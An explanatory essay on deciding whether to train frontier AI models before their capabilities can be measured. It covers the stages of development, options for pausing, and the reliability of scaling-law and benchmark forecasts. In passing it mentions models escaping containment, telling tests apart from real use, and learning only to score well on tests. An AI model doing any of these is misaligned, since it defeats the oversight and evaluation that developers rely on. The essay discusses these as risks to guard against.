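# Deciding whether to train an AI model before its capabilities can be measured

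## What can be known before training, during it and before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. A company can decide not to train such a model, or it can train the model and then decide not to release it. The first decision has to rest on a forecast of what the model would be able to do, because there is no model to test yet, while the second can draw on test results.

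Before training a model, developers can predict some broad measures of its performance fairly closely, but it is much harder to predict whether the model could help a novice build a weapon. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was a little too modest when he told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that, until the company trains a model, predicting its abilities is "like a fun guessing game" (quoted in Barnett and Thiergart, *Declare and Justify*, 2024).

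A forecast of a model's capabilities shares most of the weaknesses of a test. In the procedure Barnett and Thiergart describe, a developer evaluates an existing model by listing the ways it could cause harm, designing proxy tasks for them, trying to get the model to do the tasks, and taking protective action if the model succeeds. For a future model, the developer must decide which lesser abilities would appear before the dangerous ones, then test today's models for those. This can still fail because nobody thought of a route to harm or because a proxy is poor. It also assumes that the lesser abilities will come first, and that the gap between them and the dangerous ones, in time and in computing power, will be wide enough for somebody to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet rigorously justify either assumption.

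### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem for technologies in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), whose main cases include nuclear power and industrial pollution. A technology is easy to change early on, when people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. They learn more later, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Control is harder by then because firms and customers have come to depend on the technology and will defend it.

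Governments face a version of this problem with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave the public exposed.

The remedies that Genus and Stirling collect from Collingridge's book include making decisions that are easy to correct, keeping several technical options open, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. The last remedy fits frontier AI poorly, because a single model can occupy a whole data centre for months.

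There is also evidence that the dilemma is less severe than its bluntest version implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Nobody can calculate every way an airliner might fail, yet civil aviation is very safe, partly because engineers build in layers of redundancy and competent organisations run standardised equipment. Risks from research itself have also been easier to manage than risks from products already in wide use. The hard cases include technologies with diffuse, poorly defined capabilities.

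A frontier model seems to belong in both groups. During training it sits in a few data centres under one company's control, so it is unusually easy to stop in practice. But developers know unusually little at that stage about what it will be able to do, because this is about as diffuse and weakly defined as a capability gets.

### From plan to release

How fast that balance shifts depends on the stage of development. The stages overlap in practice, but the order is stable enough to follow.

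A company that is planning a training run knows the inputs well. The main one is training compute, the total amount of arithmetic the training will take. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, says a developer should by then also have on file the start and end dates, a description of the data, the location and security of the computers, and plans for testing. It should also have an expected capability level, because sixteen companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 to assess risks before and during training where appropriate. Belfield notes that an outsider could check these items against one another, since compute, data and duration should be in some proportion to the predicted capability. A forecast could pass this check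 and still be wrong, and Belfield accepts that surprises will happen during training despite everyone's best efforts.

Before training begins, the company has spent little on the model itself, and dropping the plan would undo nearly everything except its spending commitments for compute. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. A commitment of that size covers far more than one model, and calling off one run would not cancel it.

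Researchers next train small models, at a fraction of the planned scale, to see which ideas work. Epoch AI says these trials are often called "derisking runs". Researchers record each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text, and use fitted formulas called scaling laws to predict the loss of the full-sized model. At this stage the evidence comes from real models, but they are weaker than the planned one.

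The trial runs and other exploratory work cost more than most people would guess. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final runs behind their released models. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million out of $5 billion), and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. These estimates are very uncertain, and OpenAI's split may have changed since 2024. If they are even roughly right, a company that cancels a final run just before it starts may already have spent most of the money for the model's compute. It does keep what it learned, and much of that will apply to its next model.

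Then the full run begins with pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer watches the loss fall, so it can tell fairly soon if the run is departing from the forecast. It also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model that researchers can test while the run continues.

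Stopping is still easy during pretraining. The company can pause, go back to an earlier checkpoint or delete everything, and it loses only the machine time. But the partly trained model can already be stolen. Barnett and Thiergart write that developers themselves acknowledge that some systems may be unsafe even to create, partly because of theft and partly because a capable enough model might break out of its containment.

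Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards the model for outputs or actions that score well. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. If a round goes badly, they can return to the pretrained model and try again, which in the past has cost a fraction of what pretraining did.

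The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute in the final training run of GPT-5 than in that of GPT-4.5, although the total including experiments was probably higher. Anyone who had used the size of the final runs to predict which model would be more capable would have been wrong. A developer that carefully tested only the pretrained model would also miss much of what the finished one can do.

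By this stage, dangerous-capability evaluations can begin in earnest. These test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a weapon. A low score means little unless testers have elicited the model's abilities well, using prompting, tools and extra training to bring out the best it can do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step could improve its performance significantly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to show that a model can have abilities that no one has noticed.

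Developers compare test results with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which company policy or law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra, then unreleased, had done so well in early tests that the company could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. That level covers models that can devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Such evidence can come only from testing an actual model, and in this case the tests did not settle whether Astra had reached the threshold.

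Many companies then use the model in-house, before or without a public release, which is called internal deployment. Staff see how the model handles real work, which is better evidence than test questions, though outsiders learn very little about it. The company can switch the model off at once but cannot undo what the model has already done. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities.

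Release brings more evidence than all the earlier stages, but by then the company has the fewest options for acting on it. Pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. How much a company can still undo depends on how it released the model. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can monitor, restrict or withdraw it. If the company has published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy, so no one can recall it.

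### Four ways to hold a model back

The word "pause" covers at least four different choices, and arguments about one of them often do not carry over to the others.

A company that decides not to train a model has only a forecast of its capabilities to go on. Not training is the strongest protection against theft, misuse and loss of control, because the model never exists. However, the company will not learn whether its forecast was right unless a competitor builds something similar.

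A developer may delay training because of the same forecast, but the forecast can be much less reliable and still justify the delay. If the worry turns out to be groundless, the company has lost some weeks or months, which it can use to train smaller models and improve its security. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). OpenAI had announced in August that it was putting its largest planned RL run on hold, which is a delay at a later stage. RL normally starts from a pretrained model, so a developer has more to examine at that point.

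Stopping training partway lets the company act on measurements of the model itself. But a partly trained model may look harmless only because its training is incomplete. The company also has to guard the weights from then on, even if it never resumes training.

The last choice is to finish the model and then withhold it or release it with restrictions, for instance to a small group of customers under close monitoring. The company has the most evidence at this point, but the decision does the least to reduce risks inside the company, because the model already exists and staff may be using it every day. The company has also already spent the money, which gives it a reason to interpret ambiguous test results generously.

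Shevlane and colleagues argued early on that evaluations should inform all of these choices. They say the first line of defence is not to train dangerous models, and they want worrying results to delay a scheduled run or pause one already under way. Before a large run, developers would test the previous generation of models and small experimental ones, and use the results to forecast how the new model will behave. They would test again at regular intervals during the run. A bad result need not end the project, because the developer could study why the problem arose, change the data or the training method, or train a smaller model than planned. Any change should address the underlying fault, since a model that has only learned to score well on the tests is no safer.

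They also advise developers to have other useful work ready for the computers if a run stops, and to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about when a model will appear. Without these preparations, a company may be unable to pause when it needs to.

The scheme relies heavily on the weaker models, which Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge is a limitation. Some abilities emerge only at larger scale, so a developer could test all its small models, see nothing alarming, and first find a dangerous ability in the full-sized one.

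## Predicting loss and benchmark scores from planned compute

Developers can usually predict a planned model's loss by extending a curve fitted to small trial runs. They are much less certain what a given loss will mean for the model's abilities. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, follow the loss closely in some cases and hardly at all in others, and researchers disagree about how common each case is.

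### From compute to loss

Two numbers describe a training run for this purpose. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. D is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The training compute C, in FLOP, is then roughly

C ≈ 6ND

Some laws also use this figure to determine which models they cover. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this shortcut with a fuller count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that they never differed by more than about 10%.

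Their paper introduced a model called Chinchilla, along with the formula that most forecasters still start from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss of the finished model. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can guess every next word. A/N^α is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, N. A sets the size of the penalty, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the matching penalty for limited data, D. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and searched for the five constants that brought the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. They got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

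Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The model's limited size adds 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34, or 0.083, to the loss, and its limited data adds 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding both to 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94.

If the developer has ten times the compute and splits it evenly, N and D each grow by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The model then has 221 billion parameters and trains on 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss comes to about 1.86. Most of that loss is E, which more compute cannot reduce.

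The 70-billion-parameter model in this example is Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions. Scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 implied that a developer with ten times the compute should use a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. Their formula gives Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens, a loss of about 1.99, worse than Chinchilla's 1.94 at roughly the same compute. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a large range of tests, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

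The constants were wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data points from the colours in one of the original paper's charts and refitted the formula to 240 of them. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors across models instead of adding them up, which made their fitting program stop too early. They had also rounded the constants too much. Another sign of a problem was that their stated ranges were too narrow, since justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

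The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these, the losses in the example become 1.97 and 1.92, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 0.05 instead of 0.07. The corrected formula still supports the practical advice to train on around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, while the faulty constants implied around 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that this advice holds up under various changes to the analysis.

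This error went unnoticed for two years in a widely used formula, which is a little alarming, but it changed the predicted loss of a 70-billion-parameter model by only about 0.04.

### How far the curve can stretch

The formula is less reliable far beyond the range of the models used to fit it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to each of four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then looked for other values of the constants that matched the same data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

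Some of that spread came from poor fitting, since the standard method had missed the best fit by 2% to 180%. Better fitting does not always remove the spread. On an artificial data set, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both provably within 1% of the best fit, yet their forecasts still differed by a factor of about 75. They propose an algorithm that computes the full range of forecasts the data allow, so that a developer doesn't have to rely on a single fitted curve.

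These factors matter less than their size suggests when predicting the loss a planned run will reach. In the worked example, ten times the compute changed the loss by less than 0.1, so two curves can predict nearly the same loss for a run even if they differ greatly on the compute needed to reach a given loss. The factors matter much more to a company that has decided a certain loss would be dangerous and wants to know how large a model it can train before reaching that loss.

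Extrapolations over shorter distances have a good record. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a run with eight times the compute of the largest fitted model landed on the predicted curve. The Marin Community makes a more ambitious claim about Delphi, a large family of models it released, in a write-up titled "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit", according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*. A single success at that distance is compatible with the findings in *Ambiguous Fits*, because one of the many curves that fit the data may well be the right one, though it is hard for a forecaster to know which.

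Predictions also depend heavily on how carefully researchers train the small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. Every training run has settings, such as how quickly the parameters change, that researchers tune by trial and error. When the team tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. One appeared at 64 combinations and became accurate at 256. Small models are very sensitive to these settings, much more so than large ones, so carelessly tuned small runs can mislead researchers even when a scaling law holds.

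Even with thorough tuning, the curves extrapolated well over roughly a factor of ten and then diverged. Most of the divergence came from different estimates of E, the irreducible part of the loss. Small models have losses far above E, so their results give little information about its value.

Adding constants to the formula does not necessarily improve its predictions. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) compared formulas with two, three and five constants on the public Pythia models. Error on the models used for fitting fell from 4.7% with two constants to 2.7% with three and 2.1% with five, but the formula with three constants predicted held-out models best.

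### From loss to test scores

Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct next token. If a larger model has a loss of 1.86 and a smaller one has a loss of 1.94, the typical probability is about 15.6% for the larger model and 14.4% for the smaller one. The difference in loss alone does not show whether the larger model could pass a chemistry exam that the smaller one fails.

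One way to find out is to forecast in two stages. The forecaster first predicts the loss from the compute, as above, but often uses the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's own questions, because that is more informative than the loss on general text. Then the forecaster converts the loss into a score with an S-shaped curve. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula:

score ≈ a · σ(b · (L − l₀)) + c

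Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constant c is the floor, such as the 25% a model would average by guessing on a test with four choices per question. The constant a is the difference between the floor and the ceiling. The score is halfway between them at the loss l₀, and b sets how steep the curve is. Since a lower loss should give a higher score, b is negative.

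Meta used this method for Llama 3 in 2024. Its researchers related training compute to the loss on correct answers and then used an S-shaped curve to forecast the finished model's scores on multiple-choice tests.

The method's weakness is that an error in the first stage can grow in the second. Suppose a four-choice test has a floor of 25%, a climb of 70 points and a steepness b of −20. If the loss forecast is off by 0.02 near the middle of the climb, the predicted score is off by about 7 points. Near the floor, the same error changes the score by less than a tenth of a point. But small models near the floor all score about 25% whatever their loss, so their scores provide almost no evidence about where the climb will begin.

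Other researchers predict the score directly from compute, without first predicting the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models, trained with about a thousandth of the compute, and used it to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the success rate, which changed smoothly even though performance on some individual problems could get worse before it got better.

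Krajewski and colleagues propose a simple formula of this kind:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the score, adjusted so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. A and α are constants that researchers fit separately for each benchmark, and they differ from the A and α in the loss formula. Suppose a model has an adjusted score of 50% and α is 0.2. Its −log Q is then 0.69. Ten times the compute multiplies this by 0.63, which gives 0.44 and an adjusted score of 65%. This formula also produces an S-shaped curve, but it has only two constants and doesn't rely on an intermediate forecast that could be wrong.

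### How often the forecasts work

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives the most pessimistic figure. It separately checked each of 46 tasks from an earlier study that had found reliable trends, and only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28 tasks, scores got worse in better models, moved up and down, were too noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

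Small changes in the set-up also altered the results. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in one group's experiments but went up and down in another's. In another comparison, measuring the loss on a different sample of text could reverse which of two training data sets looked better.

However, the 39% figure rests on a strict standard. A task counted as predictable only if it followed a straight line once the loss had been suitably rescaled. Tasks that followed an S-shaped curve with a sudden climb counted as failures, on the grounds that such curves are hard to extrapolate. Forecasters using the two-stage method expect an S-shaped curve, so the figure may understate how many tasks they can predict. But S-shaped curves are still hard to extrapolate, because forecasters have to predict the climb before seeing it.

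Krajewski and colleagues challenged the pessimistic view in December 2025. In 130 experiments, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. They fitted the direct formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The forecasts were off by 2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. In a comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method.

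Both findings can be right, because they come from different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe and data mixture the same across their main experiments, and they excluded from the fit any model that scored less than 5 points above chance. Their result therefore applies to benchmarks on which small models have already started to make progress. When they switched to a data set of general web text, the models' scores on code and maths dropped to chance, so there was no trend to fit. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at a wider range of tasks and at experiments whose details varied, which is closer to the position of someone who does not yet know which abilities will matter.

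The two-stage method has also had successes. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, the researchers used a method based on the one for Llama 3 to forecast the benchmark score of the run that matched the predicted loss curve, and the run matched that forecast too.

Scores on problems that need a written solution are harder to forecast than scores on multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* that none of the 46 tasks Lourie, Hu and Cho examined needed a written solution. Schaeffer's team tested the Pythia models on two sets of maths problems and tried to predict the results of the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, from smaller models and from checkpoints. Forecasts from compute became reliable only when the fit included a model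 trained with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. When models had 10,000 attempts at each problem and one correct attempt was enough, the fit had to include a model trained with at least about a thirtieth of that compute.

For a planned run of 10^26 FLOP, a factor of 100 would require a comparable model trained with at least 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the compute used for Chinchilla. A large developer may have such a model from its previous generation, but the quick, cheap trials that come before a run will often be too small.

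A more flexible approach is to let a neural network learn what progress usually looks like. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained one on the public records of 144 training runs. On 66 tasks, its forecasts missed by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the curves had the unfair advantage of using the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, as ranges meant to contain the right answer 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time.

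But this network predicts the rest of a run from the first 20% of it, so a developer could use it to decide whether to continue a run but not whether to start one. About 90% of its advantage over the S-shaped curves came from its greater flexibility and its use of the run's score history, which does not exist before training.

### Sudden gains

People worry most about forecasts that miss a sudden jump. If a task requires ten correct steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^10, assuming for simplicity that the steps are independent.

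| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When the model's accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 70%, the score hardly changes. When it rises from 80% to 90%, the score goes from 11% to 35%. Someone who looks only at the right-hand column will think the ability appeared suddenly.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models below a certain size do no better than chance, while larger ones suddenly succeed. They called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Steady improvement looks like a jump when a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, but the same models often improve smoothly when the score gives partial credit.

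The table shows how both descriptions can fit the same model. It also suggests forecasting the logarithm of the score, because the logarithm of p^10 is ten times the logarithm of p and so changes about as smoothly as the success rate at each step. This is one reason it made sense for OpenAI and for Krajewski and colleagues to do so. The method still requires some successes to measure. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts, so a test with a few hundred questions will probably record a zero.

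Even when a smooth score is available, the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, since a computer program with one fatal error in ten lines does not run. The forecaster then has to convert the smooth score into an all-or-nothing one, which magnifies the errors. If the forecast success rate for each step is 85%, give or take 5 points, the forecast for a ten-step task is anywhere from 11% to 35%. Real tasks add more uncertainty because steps differ in difficulty and some models can notice and correct their own mistakes.

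The choice of score does not explain every jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite later work in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" whatever the measure. Other researchers have found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a particular level. If that is right, what the model can do may really change at that point, and results from models with higher loss will not reveal the change.

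Schaeffer and other colleagues later described a further problem with multiple-choice tests. A model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any of the wrong ones. The score therefore depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong options, which can change erratically as models grow. Suppose a small model gets a question right by giving the correct option 30% and no wrong option more than 25%. A larger model gives the correct option 35% but one wrong option 40%, so it gets the question wrong even though the probability of the correct option has risen. Researchers can predict that probability quite well from compute, but to predict the score they would also have to predict the probability of each wrong option.

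### Signals that come before the score moves

If a benchmark shows no progress until late, researchers can look for another measurement that changes earlier. Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed in 2024 to give small models extra training on the task, which is called finetuning. A finetuned model starts to succeed at a smaller size than an ordinary one. The researchers varied the amount of finetuning and measured how that size shifted, which let them estimate when ordinary models would begin to succeed. In some cases they correctly predicted this for models with up to four times more compute. That range is useful but short, and the method works only if somebody has already thought of the task and collected examples of it.

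*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints of varying strength to the test questions, without changing the models, so that small models that would otherwise score zero get some right. It fits one formula to the combined effects of compute and hints, then uses that formula to predict how a larger model will score without hints.

Measuring how well a model predicts somebody else's solution can also help with forecasting. A model that cannot solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave models solutions written by stronger models and recorded how highly the weaker model ranked each token in the solution. They built 80 measures from these records, some of which gave more weight to rare words or to places where the model's predictions were uncertain.

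They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters whose developers have published many of its checkpoints. Using the first 80,000 steps of training, they predicted its scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, nearly 18 times as many. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, against 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The new measures were more accurate on five of the ten benchmarks and less accurate on the rest, in one case by almost 7 points compared with the forecast from compute. Their average error was lower mostly because they avoided the very large errors of the older methods.

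This experiment also began with a run already under way, but Patel and colleagues tried a version that a developer could use before starting one. They trained models of only 4 million parameters on 25 different data sets and ranked the data sets by how well the models followed the written solutions. In more than 85% of pairs, the higher-ranked data set also produced the better billion-parameter model, and the ranking used about a hundred-thousandth of that model's compute. Predicting which of two models will be better is easier than predicting how good either will be. The comparison is enough for a company choosing its training data, but not for one that needs to know whether a model will reach a dangerous level of ability.

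Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar for maths problems. When they based forecasts on the probability a model gave to a correct written solution, the constants in their formula stayed stable even when they used models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target. For forecasts based on compute alone, the constants were stable only when the models' compute was within a factor of roughly 30 to 300 of the target's. Despite this difference, the two kinds of forecast were about equally accurate.

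### What has worked at frontier scale

Few of these results come from models near the frontier. Chinchilla was among the strongest language models of 2022, and the forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3 also concerned leading models of their time. These cases give good reason to think that developers can predict loss and some benchmark scores for very large runs, but in each case the developer chose what to predict and publish. The studies that measured errors across many benchmarks used much smaller models.

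| Study | Evidence for the forecast | Largest model tested | Distance of the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Smaller finished models | 17 billion parameters | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Smaller models and checkpoints | 12 billion parameters | About 100 times the compute | About 10% of the negative log success rate |
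| Hu and colleagues | First 20% of the same run | 12 billion parameters | The rest of the run | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | Early checkpoints of the same run | 7 billion parameters | About 18 times the steps | 2.4 points (root mean square) |

Larger models may even be easier to forecast. They are less sensitive to their training settings, and a developer with a strong previous model has a starting point that university researchers lack. Still, nobody has shown publicly that an error of 2 points on a 17-billion-parameter model would stay that small on a model many times larger.

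The greater difficulty is that all the formulas in this table describe pretraining, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that later training can reshape benchmark scores and that their formula may need changing to cover it. Patel and colleagues did follow one 7-billion-parameter model through post-training. They could forecast their measures of how well it tracked written solutions at up to nearly twice the training compute, but they did not forecast benchmark scores there. They also have not tested the method on agents, and forecasting agents' skills or a model's ability to help build a weapon has its own problems.

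A change in training data can also make a forecast wrong. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if their networks differ in size or design. This relationship no longer holds when the data change, so a developer that adds many biology papers to its next model's training data could predict the loss almost perfectly and still misjudge what the model knows about biology.

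## Forecasting agent skills and dangerous capabilities

A company worried about catastrophe needs to know whether its planned model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish or guide a novice through making a pathogen. These tasks take many steps over hours or weeks, and small trial models mostly cannot do them. GPT-4 was the strongest public model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, yet it failed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A trial model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute would probably score zero on any realistic hacking exercise, so forecasters would have no trend to extend.

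Forecasters therefore look at finished models from earlier generations, including those of competitors. These models have gone through post-training and can use tools, so they have at least some of the skills in question. But they differ in data, design and training method, which the best scaling experiments hold fixed, so forecasts based on them are much less accurate.

### Forecasts from earlier models

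In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws. They collected the benchmark scores of about 100 public models and found the combination of scores that varied most between models. This one combination accounted for around 80% of the variation, so a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others, and one number can represent its general capability. Among models built in the same way, this number rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute. An S-shaped curve then converts it into a score on a particular benchmark. With this method they could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

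Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that the method requires a forecaster to test a new family of models on several benchmarks before making predictions about it. This is awkward for anyone who has not yet trained the model. Using an older family's curve avoids the testing, but it ignores improvements in algorithms and so tends to give forecasts that are too low.

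Pimpale and colleagues, working with the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried a method that needs no information about the new model except when it will come out. It has two equations:

R = c·t + d

score = σ(e·R + f)

Here t is the release date and R is the chess-style rating of the best model at that date on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. σ is the same S-shaped function as before, and c, d, e and f are constants that the researchers fitted to past models. Substituting the first equation into the second gives an S-shaped curve over time, which they could have fitted directly. Using the rating as an intermediate step lets them fit the second equation to every rated model, rather than only the few that were the best available when they were released.

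They compared six methods on 38 models by repeatedly fitting each one to older models and predicting newer models' scores on six benchmarks. The method above had a typical error (root mean square) of 9.5 percentage points. Replacing the Chatbot Arena rating with a general-capability score like Ruan's reduced this to 8.2 points. Methods that started from training compute instead of the date had errors of 10.5 to 19.7 points. Some test periods lasted only two months, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

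A date predicts better than compute because it also reflects the progress in algorithms and data that companies have made by then. But relying on the date is a serious drawback when deciding on a single training run, because the forecast describes the best model anyone will have in a given month. A company planning an unusually large run would get the same forecast as one planning a small run.

Pimpale and colleagues then made forecasts for three benchmarks that test agents. SWE-Bench Verified contains real programming problems, Cybench contains hacking exercises, and RE-Bench contains research engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts. They made low-elicitation forecasts for a simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and high-elicitation forecasts based on the best publicly reported results, which usually come from more elaborate agents.

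| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Expected date of a strong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% around March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% around December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 around December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume high elicitation, and the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The RE-Bench interval covers almost eight years, so it is little help to a company that has to decide this quarter whether to train a model.

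On SWE-Bench Verified, the high forecast was somewhat too high and the low one much too low. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and by then mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent program, was scoring over 74% with the best models. The forecasters had expected such scores to require a lot of work on the agent software, but companies had trained much of that skill into the models. Cybench scores rose faster than either forecast. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of the benchmark's exercises when given 30 attempts at each. That test is more generous than the one in the forecast, but the gap is large. The RE-Bench forecast is harder to score because METR now uses those tasks mainly as part of a larger set.

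A company worried about catastrophe cares more about the best performance anyone could get from a given amount of compute than about the average model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this upper boundary from thousands of post-trained models in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimate the score that 98% of models fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, that score is 56% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 54% on a set of hard maths problems.

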